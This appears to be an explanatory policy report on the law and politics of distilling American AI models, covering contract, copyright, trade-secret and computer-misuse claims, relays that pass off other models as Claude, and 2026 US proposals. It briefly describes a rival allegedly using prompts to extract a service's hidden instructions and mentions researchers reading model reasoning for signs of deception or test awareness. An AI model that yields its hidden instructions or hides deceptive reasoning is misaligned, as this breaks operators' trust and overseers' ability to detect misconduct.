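American courts generally enforce terms that customers accept by clicking a button. Someone who signs up under a false name is still bound by the agreement, and the lie may give the provider a claim for fraud. But the person who clicked may work for an account merchant or a relay, not for the laboratory that wanted the data. To hold the laboratory liable, the provider would have to show that this person acted for it, or that it knowingly got them to break their contract, which is a separate wrong in American and English law.

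Terms of service are harder to enforce against people who obtain a model's answers second-hand. Henderson and Lemley explain that terms bind only those who deal with the provider and don't "run with" the output to whoever obtains it next. If a user posts Claude's answers online, a competitor who trains on them has broken no promise to Anthropic. A laboratory that buys a relay's logs has made no promise either, but Anthropic could argue that the laboratory knowingly encouraged the relay to break its own.

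Anthropic's own contract limits how much the company could recover. The contract caps each side's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and excludes lost profits. It makes an exception for claims brought by third parties, but not for claims against a customer who trains a rival model. If DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude cost about $7,500, as estimated earlier, a claim under the contract alone would be worth no more than that, and might be worth nothing if the accounts ran on free credit.

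OpenAI's 2025 agreement protects the company better. Its liability cap doesn't apply to wilful misconduct, and a customer who breaks the usage restrictions can be liable for lost profits. California law, which governs most of both companies' contracts, doesn't let a contract limit damages for deliberate injury. But the state's supreme court held in 2025 that this rule doesn't apply to a breach of contract alone. Anthropic would have to prove fraud or some other wrong besides the breach to recover more than its own cap. It could also ask a court to order the distiller to stop.

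Both companies send most disputes to private arbitration. This could help them against a Chinese company, because China has joined the New York Convention, a treaty under which courts enforce foreign arbitration awards with limited exceptions. No such treaty requires Chinese courts to enforce American court judgments. But a company that had used other people's accounts would argue that it never agreed to arbitrate.

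### Are the terms enforceable at all?

Henderson and Lemley doubt that a court would enforce many of these restrictions, even against a customer who clearly accepted them. They start from the view that providers probably don't own their models' output. They argue that it would be strange if a dictionary's publisher could stop readers from using a word they had learned from it.

Federal copyright law can also override a state-law claim, such as breach of contract, if the claim would give the provider much the same control as a copyright. American courts disagree about when this happens. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court enforced a licence that restricted the use of telephone listings, which copyright didn't protect, reasoning that a contract binds only the people who agree to it. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), another appeals court threw out a claim that Google had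 broken a website's terms by copying song lyrics from it.

Clauses that restrict competition may also be unenforceable in California, which voids many contracts that stop people from carrying on a lawful business. For agreements between companies, its courts ask whether the restriction harms competition more than it helps. A clause that stops a customer from training any rival model would be harder to justify than one that stops the customer from reselling its account.

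Henderson and Lemley noted in 2024 that no AI company had gone to court to enforce its terms, although the companies could afford lawyers and had clear test cases. Henderson and Lemley want lawmakers, not companies, to decide which uses of AI to forbid.

The best reply is that a provider sells a service as well as text, and can decide who may use it and how. Promises not to give a false identity, resell an account or come back after a ban have little to do with copyright, so a court could enforce them even if it refused to enforce the ban on training. *ProCD* also supports holding customers to the conditions they had to accept to get answers.

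The lack of lawsuits is weaker evidence than it seems, because closing an account is much cheaper than suing. Arbitration is also private, so a dispute could end without becoming public. This argument works well for someone who runs thousands of fraudulent accounts, but less well for a company that signs up under its own name, pays the full price, and trains a model on the answers.

### Does anyone own the copyright?

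American copyright requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). The US Copyright Office says that prompts alone generally don't give a person enough control over the result to count as its author. An ordinary answer from Claude therefore probably has no copyright owner in the United States, although a customer may own any part she wrote herself.

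In countries that do protect some machine output, the customer is likely to own it. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognised a man's copyright in an image he had made by choosing and adjusting prompts and settings. Under British law, the author of a computer-generated work is the person who made the arrangements for creating it. That could be the provider, but Anthropic and OpenAI assign whatever rights they have to the customer. Anthropic does so only if the customer complies with its terms, so in Britain it might try to claim the copyright in answers that a distiller collected.

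A recent American ruling gives providers only limited help. In September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Ross Intelligence had no fair-use defence for copying Westlaw's summaries of legal cases to train a rival search tool. But Westlaw had a copyright to enforce because its human editors had written the summaries. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed this was not a generative AI case, but that lawyers expect to test its reasoning in AI lawsuits anyway. If courts extend the ruling to generative AI, providers could themselves face stronger claims from writers whose work they trained on.

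American law also forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. That probably doesn't protect Anthropic's encrypted reasoning traces, because a model wrote them and they are therefore unlikely to be copyrighted.

### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. American law forbids acquiring one by theft or misrepresentation but allows reverse engineering, which means working out how a product functions by studying it. A model's weights are a good example of a trade secret, but a distiller never obtains them. Ordinary answers are hard to call trade secrets, since the provider sends them to customers and Anthropic's terms describe outputs as the customer's confidential information.

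The hidden reasoning is the best candidate, because Anthropic encrypts it. Anthropic could argue that a lab that extracted it used false identities to obtain something no customer was meant to see. The lab could answer that it asked a public service questions and read the replies.

In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), the defendants used a program to collect millions of insurance quotes from a website where anyone could look up a single quote. A federal appeals court held that taking so many could still be improper. A provider could argue the same about millions of ordinary model answers, but it would have to explain what secret those answers reveal together.

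A trade-secret claim has two advantages over a contract claim. It can be brought against a buyer of logs who knew, or had reason to know, that someone had acquired the secret improperly. It can also cover sales abroad. In *Motorola v. Hytera* (2024), an appeals court allowed damages for a Chinese company's worldwide sales because the company had promoted the products in the United States.

### Computer misuse

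The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or going beyond the access allowed. The Supreme Court read it narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database for money hadn't broken this law, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was improper. A customer who trains a model on answers from a valid account is in a similar position.

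Returning after a ban is riskier. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company broke the law by continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook had told it to stop and tried to block it. A distiller who opens new accounts under false names after a ban has done something similar, and using a stolen API key is even more clearly unauthorised access. To sue, a provider generally has to show losses of at least $5,000 in a year, which can include the cost of investigating. Britain's Computer Misuse Act also makes it a crime to knowingly gain unauthorised access to a program or data.

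These laws deal with how someone got into the system, so they give the provider no claim against a developer who finds the model's answers on a public website.

### Court cases so far

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on distillation through a language model's API. One of the closest American lawsuits is OpenEvidence's case against Pathway Medical, filed in February 2025 under contract, trade-secret and computer-misuse law. OpenEvidence, which runs an AI service for doctors, alleged that its rival used someone else's medical identification number to gain access, then used prompts to extract the service's hidden instructions. Such instructions are much easier to identify as a secret than an ability spread across millions of answers.

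A Chinese court went further in protecting a model. In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for the company behind the video app Douyin against the maker of a camera app. The two apps' models for turning faces into cartoons had very similar structures and parameters, and the court treated the copying as unfair competition. A distilled model has its own parameters, so the ruling doesn't settle whether distillation is unfair competition.

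China's revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since October 2025, may be more useful. It forbids businesses from using fraud or bypassing technical controls to obtain data that another business lawfully holds. Opening thousands of false accounts could fit that description. But a laboratory accused of this would reply that, under Anthropic's terms, the customer owns the outputs. An American provider that refuses to serve China might also struggle to show that it lost business there.

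### What a deceived customer can claim

Suppose the programmer from the earlier example pays a relay $100 for model A and receives model B, which is worth $10. The relay has broken its contract, even if it didn't know about the switch. Damages usually equal the difference in value between what she was promised and what she received, here $90. She might also recover the cost of repairing bad code, if that loss was foreseeable and the relay's terms didn't exclude it.

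Fraud is harder to prove. She would have to show that the relay knew its label was false or didn't care whether it was true, and that she relied on the label and lost money. A relay that bought its access from another reseller could say that its supplier had deceived it too. Honest labels, like those on the degraded endpoints in the CISPA audit, would also weaken her case.

The legal question is different when the model is genuine but runs at lower precision or reasons less, because the seller may not have promised otherwise. A proposed class action against the AI search company Perplexity could show how courts treat services that quietly get worse. Law360's *Perplexity AI Limits Research Tool's Functions, Users Claim* reports that two customers accuse the company of selling fixed-term subscriptions and then "dramatically" cutting what they could use, without notice. Their claim concerns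 reduced services, not a different model under the same name.

### Passing another model off as Claude

The provider whose name a relay misuses has its own claims. One in English law is passing off, a civil wrong that doesn't depend on a contract. The provider has to prove three things, which the House of Lords set out in 1990 in a case about lemon juice sold in plastic lemons.

1. **Goodwill:** the provider has customers in the country who associate the name with its product.
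2. **Misrepresentation:** the seller leads customers to believe that what they are buying is that product.
3. **Damage:** the deception harms the provider's goodwill, or is likely to.

Suppose a relay sells GLM-4-9B to British customers as Claude. Anthropic has customers in Britain, so it should be able to prove goodwill there. The model label on each answer is a misrepresentation even if the customers know the relay is unofficial, because they still believe Claude is answering. Anthropic has to prove the switch, but not that the relay meant to deceive anyone. A fingerprint test alone might not be enough to prove it. Payment records showing that the relay bought no access to Claude would be much stronger evidence.

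To show damage, Anthropic could point to customers who would otherwise have bought from it, and to others who decided that Claude performed poorly. It would have trouble proving lost sales to people it refuses to serve. A relay's customers in China also couldn't establish goodwill in Britain, however many there were.

The same tort can cover selling a cheap Claude model as an expensive one. In *Spalding v. Gamage* (1915), a shop sold a manufacturer's discarded footballs as the manufacturer's new and improved model. The manufacturer won even though it had made both kinds.

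Trademark law is usually simpler for a provider that has registered its name. In Britain and the EU, using an identical name for an identical service can infringe a trademark even without proof that customers were confused. American law also forbids misleading customers about who made a product (false designation of origin), and this protects unregistered names too. A relay may be allowed to use the word "Claude" to describe the real model, but not when it serves a different one. China generally gives a trademark to whoever files first, so a provider that hasn't registered there may have to rely on unfair-competition law.

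A company that presents somebody else's model as its own is harder to sue under American trademark law. In *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), the Supreme Court held that the "origin" of goods means the producer of the goods on sale, not the author of the ideas in them. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model could therefore claim to be the producer of the resulting model. An original developer that wants credit is safer requiring it in the licence.

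### Consumer and unfair-competition law

Regulators can act against substitution without waiting for a customer to sue.

| Place | What the law forbids | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Deceptive claims that are likely to affect a customer's decision | The Federal Trade Commission, and customers under many state laws |
| European Union | Misleading consumers about a product's main characteristics, with separate rules on advertising to businesses | National authorities, and consumers harmed by the practice |
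| United Kingdom | Misleading consumers about a product, with separate rules on marketing to businesses | The Competition and Markets Authority, which can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover |
| China | Defrauding consumers, making false commercial claims, and causing confusion with another company's well-known name | Market regulators, consumers and competing businesses |

These laws generally don't require a regulator to prove that the seller meant to deceive, so a case is easier to make than one for fraud. In China, a consumer who does prove fraud can get three times the price on top of a refund, with a minimum of 500 yuan, or about $70. That minimum could matter a lot to relay customers who spend only small sums.

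A programmer who buys model access for her job usually isn't a consumer under EU or British law, and may not be one in China. She would have to rely on her contract, or hope that a regulator enforced the rules that protect businesses. Regulators can realistically pursue a large cloud host, which has assets and a reputation to lose, but a relay with no known owner can ignore a fine.

### When the customer broke the rules too

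A customer in an unsupported country who buys through a relay may still have rights, because the relay promised her Claude and took her money. If she never opened an account with Anthropic, she never agreed to its terms, and breaking a company's regional policy isn't in itself a crime.

The relay might argue that the deal was illegal and that no court should help either side. English courts have weighed such arguments case by case since *Patel v. Mirza* (2016), which let a man recover money he had paid under an illegal agreement to trade on inside information. Someone who had only got around a private company's sales policy should have a stronger claim than he did. But if she had used a false identity or knowingly bought stolen access, a court would have more reason to reject her claim.

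In China, a court might hold the contract void because the relay failed to register. It would then usually order the money returned and divide the losses according to fault. The buyer might get a refund, but not compensation for not receiving the Claude answers she was promised.

She would have little chance against Anthropic, which took no money from her and may have been a victim of the same relay. Complaining could lead Anthropic to close her own account, if she has one, and her employer might learn that she had sent its code through an unknown server.

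Her biggest difficulty is the practical one of finding the relay's owner, proving which model had answered requests weeks earlier, and paying a lawyer to recover what might be 100 yuan. If she paid through WeChat, Alipay or a shopping site, asking that platform for a refund may be worth more to her than any of these legal claims.

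## Who gains and who loses if distillation is restricted?

American providers have uncertain claims against a laboratory in China under existing law, so much of the debate in 2026 has been about new restrictions. The proposals range from helping companies share information to freezing a laboratory's assets. Frontier model providers would gain from nearly all of them. Whether the public would also gain depends on how strong the arguments for restriction are.

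### Paying for research

American laboratories spend billions of dollars on computing power for training and try to earn it back from subscriptions and API fees. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* argues that this stops working if a rival can copy a model's abilities and give them away. In an interview with Johnson (2026) for *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, Republican congressman Pat Harrigan warned that China could stay six to 12 months behind for "5 to 10% of the spend", wait for the American market to falter, and then overtake. He gave no basis for the percentages, and Treasury Secretary Bessent has argued that a country relying on distillation can never get ahead.

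Suppose a model costs $2 billion to develop and earns $200 million a month, after running costs, until a cheap rival matches it. The developer needs ten months to recover its costs. If the rival arrives after six months, the developer is $800 million short. If restrictions delay the rival by three months, the shortfall drops to $200 million, but customers pay the higher price for those three months. Customers gain only if the extra income pays for research that would not otherwise happen, and neither Harrigan nor Just Security estimates how much research that would be.

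Some evidence suggests that restrictions can cause delays. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.AI planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November but had not done so by late that month. One anonymous person familiar with the matter partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Those safeguards came from the American companies, not from any new law. Meanwhile, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, based on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let GLM-5.4 match models about three to four times that size. If that is true, a laboratory that can copy less can make up some of the loss through its own engineering.

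### Armed forces, criminals and chips

The military argument starts from good evidence. Just Security cites a study of nearly 3,000 AI-related Chinese defence contracts. The study found that abilities developed in commercial laboratories regularly reach the armed forces. Just Security also cites dozens of military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models.

Restrictions are more likely to delay the strongest general models than to keep answers from American models out of military research. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026) describes researchers using distillation to make small, specialised models that run locally. A project like that may need only a few thousand answers, and a provider looking for campaigns of millions of exchanges could easily miss it.

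The argument about criminals is even weaker. The evidence that distillation removes safeguards is mixed, and anyone who can fine-tune an open-weight model can weaken its safeguards, however its developer trained it. The danger comes mainly from publishing the weights of a very capable model, which a lab can do without distillation.

Supporters also say that distillation undermines controls on chip exports. FDD Action (2026), an American campaign group, calls it a loophole that lets China avoid training its own models. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the American share of the world's high-end AI computing power at about 74% and China's at 14%. A laboratory that buys a teacher model's answers can skip some of the work that requires high-end chips.

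A lab that distills other companies' models still needs chips. People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters, in a report carried by The Business Times, that the company expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing power. That loss would matter less if Claude's answers could replace chips. Distillation therefore weakens US export controls on chips without defeating them. Washington also weakened the controls in January 2026, when it stopped presuming that it would refuse sales of certain advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese commercial buyers and began judging each case separately.

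Anthropic also has a stake in this argument. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that the company cited distillation in July when it urged the government to tighten export controls. Tighter controls would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors whether or not they distil.

### The cost to users and smaller developers

Fedasiuk (2026) points out in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that every AI laboratory distils. A general ban would be unenforceable because any customer can turn purchased answers into training data. Even if a ban worked, he argues, it would protect two or three leading companies and harm everyone who adapts their work. Users would lose cheaper models, and researchers would lose open models they can inspect and modify.

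Supporters of restriction reply that they object to fraud, not to distillation, and that a start-up can get permission or use an open-weight model as a teacher. This is a good answer as long as such models remain available. NVIDIA used teachers from MiniMax and Alibaba, and severe sanctions on those companies could make it harder for American developers to use these lawful alternatives to Claude.

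The reply also fails for proposals that go beyond fraud. Just Security notes that Benjamin Jensen, a Washington policy analyst, urged Congress in May 2025 testimony to criminalize intentional distillation that breaks a provider's terms of service. A company could then change what counts as a crime by editing its terms. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, objects that terms of service are private contracts that change often and forbid many harmless things.

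Opponents add that the companies asking for protection trained their own models on other people's work without permission. Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Just Security answers that copyright owners can sue American companies in American courts, that scraping the web did not involve tens of thousands of false accounts, and that the government's interest in security doesn't depend on whether those companies behaved well. That answer justifies action against fraud and military use, but it does much less to justify protecting the providers' income, because writers and artists say the providers have reduced their income too.

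### From the April memo to the November chip rule

The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act and approved it 43–0 on 22 April. Kratsios issued his White House memo the next day. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the administration promises in the memo to tell American AI companies who is distilling their models and how, to develop defences with them, and to help them coordinate. It also promises to "explore a range of measures" against foreign distillers, but the memo doesn't impose any. On 24 April the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message.

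The release of Kimi K3 in July widened the argument to the use of Chinese models in general. On 21 July Bessent threatened sanctions against laboratories that had built their models on "theft", and said the government was finding watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones. Anthropic began watermarking Claude's text only in August, so he probably meant another company's mark or used the word loosely. Fedasiuk describes two camps in Washington. One wants to restrict or ban Chinese models on American infrastructure, partly for security reasons unrelated to distillation. The other includes software engineers who rely on those models and fear higher costs. Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, said American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that cost less than American ones.

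Congress is considering several narrower bills. One would exempt companies from antitrust law when they share information about AI security risks in good faith, according to *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides. The AI Cyber Defense Act, which Harrigan and Whitesides proposed in October, would have NIST, the government's standards institute, define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for preventing them. Another bill would instead promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

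In November the Commerce Department restricted access to computing power instead. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the new rule is meant to stop companies from China and other restricted countries from training advanced models on American chips in foreign data centres. The rule also requires new licences for selling advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on.

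### What is in force in December 2026

The chip rule, which took effect on 19 November, is the only one of these measures that directly restricts Chinese laboratories. The memo is government policy but creates no offence. Companies can ignore the September advisory's requests to detect distillers, weaken the answers distillers receive, and share intelligence.

None of the bills on distillation appears to have become law. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the government had put no company on the Entity List over distillation. This list names foreign organisations to which American companies can't export controlled goods without a licence. On 15 November, Hansen (2026, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*) was still urging Congress to pass the model theft bill and the government to list the accused laboratories. Supporters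 could attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports had passed the full House and a Senate committee by mid-October. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

### Who the model theft bill would reach

A small change in a definition can decide whether a law affects six laboratories or thousands of developers. In the version of the bill that the U.S. House of Representatives published in April, merely breaking a provider's ban on training can count as an attack, and the penalties apply to foreign "entities of concern". That category covers anyone based in China or Russia and any other foreign person who carries out such an attack. A Canadian start-up that paid Anthropic under its own name and trained a rival model on Claude's answers could therefore face sanctions,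 while an American start-up that did the same could not.

The bill lets officials infer a customer's purpose from the volume, pattern and timing of requests, and from their concentration on particular skills. These signs can also make a researcher or an independent tester look like a distiller. The State Department would publish a list of attackers, and the bill has no procedure for challenging a listing. Maldonado wants the government to publish a summary of its evidence in each case, because the accusations are likely to come from companies that compete with the accused. She would also limit the offence to intentional account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and explicitly protect academic research, security testing and open-source development.

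Under the bill's separate definition for relays, a foreign business is a "fraudulent account network provider" if it knowingly sells access that lets entities of concern get around an AI provider's regional limits. Since everyone in China who isn't an American counts as an entity of concern, a relay that serves only students there would qualify. The bill exempts tools that only help people in countries such as China reach the internet for free expression.

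The bill also has gaps. It defines an attack by how someone queried the model, so a laboratory that bought a relay's logs without sending a request itself might escape the definition. It requires officials to vote on adding an attacker to the Entity List only if the attack takes place after the first official assessment, which could take 180 days. The alleged copying of Fable 5 for Kimi K3 therefore would not trigger a vote, though the president could still impose sanctions for it. The Commerce Department can also add Moonshot to the list under its existing powers.

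Adding a company to the Entity List may not achieve much. The Commerce Department listed Z.AI in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, but the company kept releasing models and, according to the September advisory, distilling American ones.

### China's threat

China's foreign ministry called the April accusations "entirely baseless" (AFP, *China calls US accusations of AI technology theft 'baseless'*, 2026). After Bessent's remarks in July, the commerce ministry accused the United States of "AI hegemonism" and threatened countermeasures (Reuters, *China says US threatens AI firms over alleged model copying*, 2026). The commerce ministry repeated the threat after the September advisory, while the foreign ministry called for cooperation between the two countries and attributed China's progress to China's own work (Associated Press, 2026).

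In its statements, the ministry has not specified what countermeasures it would take. Just Security considers action against American AI companies fairly harmless, since they sell little in China. It worries more about limits on critical minerals, because the United States has little capacity to separate heavy rare earths. If China imposed such limits, American manufacturers with no part in the dispute would bear much of the burden of protecting AI companies.

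### Side effects

Stricter identity checks burden honest customers everywhere and give those in China more reason to use relays. If enforcement then raises relay prices, laboratories can afford the increase more easily than students can.

If ordinary people in China could buy access directly from the provider, relays would carry less innocent traffic, so distillers using them would be harder to hide. Laboratories could sign up directly too, but the provider would at least know more about its customers than it does when they come through a relay.

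Safety researchers read a model's reasoning for signs that it is planning to deceive someone or has realised that it is being tested, so they lose information when providers hide it. Maldonado's proposed legal protection would keep researchers from being punished, but it wouldn't require companies to show their models' reasoning. Providers could show it to approved researchers, but they would then be choosing who examines their own products.

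Antitrust law hinders the cooperation that the White House wants. Just Security reports that companies had shared little about distillation as of April because they were unsure what the law allowed. It argues that most narrow exchanges of security information would survive a legal challenge, and recommends official guidance first and a statutory exemption later. Whitesides's bill would create the exemption and let the attorney general seek a court order against companies that abuse it. The bill also covers agreements to delay or limit the release of high-risk models, if the companies give written notice. Such agreements could make the public safer, but they could also let a few leading companies delay a product that customers want, so they need closer supervision than the sharing of suspicious network addresses.

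### Comparing the proposals

| Measure | Large Chinese laboratory | Relay | Small developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared information and voluntary standards | Providers find its accounts sooner, but it pays no penalty | Loses accounts at several providers at once | One false alarm could cost it access to several models |
| Public list of attackers | Damages its reputation and perhaps its sales abroad | Little effect on an anonymous operator | A foreign developer could appear on it for breaking terms |
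| Entity List | Finds American chips and other controlled goods harder to buy | Little effect, since it can rent servers and buy accounts | A foreign developer on the list loses the same supplies |
| Freezing assets and banning transactions | Loses American payments, hosting and partners | Could lose payment and hosting services, if officials can identify its owner | May need legal advice before using a Chinese model |
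| November chip rule | Has less computing power overseas | Little effect | May find computing power scarcer in the five named countries |
| Making it a crime to distil in breach of terms | Hard to prosecute from the United States | Hard to prosecute if its owner is abroad or unknown | Americans face the greatest risk, because prosecutors can reach them |

The chip rule is likely to hurt a large laboratory most, but it gives the laboratory no reason to stop distilling because it applies either way. It may even make American models' answers more valuable to a laboratory with fewer chips. Just Security's plan would give laboratories a reason to stop by starting with export listings, moving to sanctions on the people and relays involved, and freezing the laboratories' assets only if they continue. Each step would have conditions for lifting it, such as ending the campaigns and closing the false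 accounts. Compliance would be hard to verify, since a laboratory could keep buying answers through a relay that nobody has connected to it.
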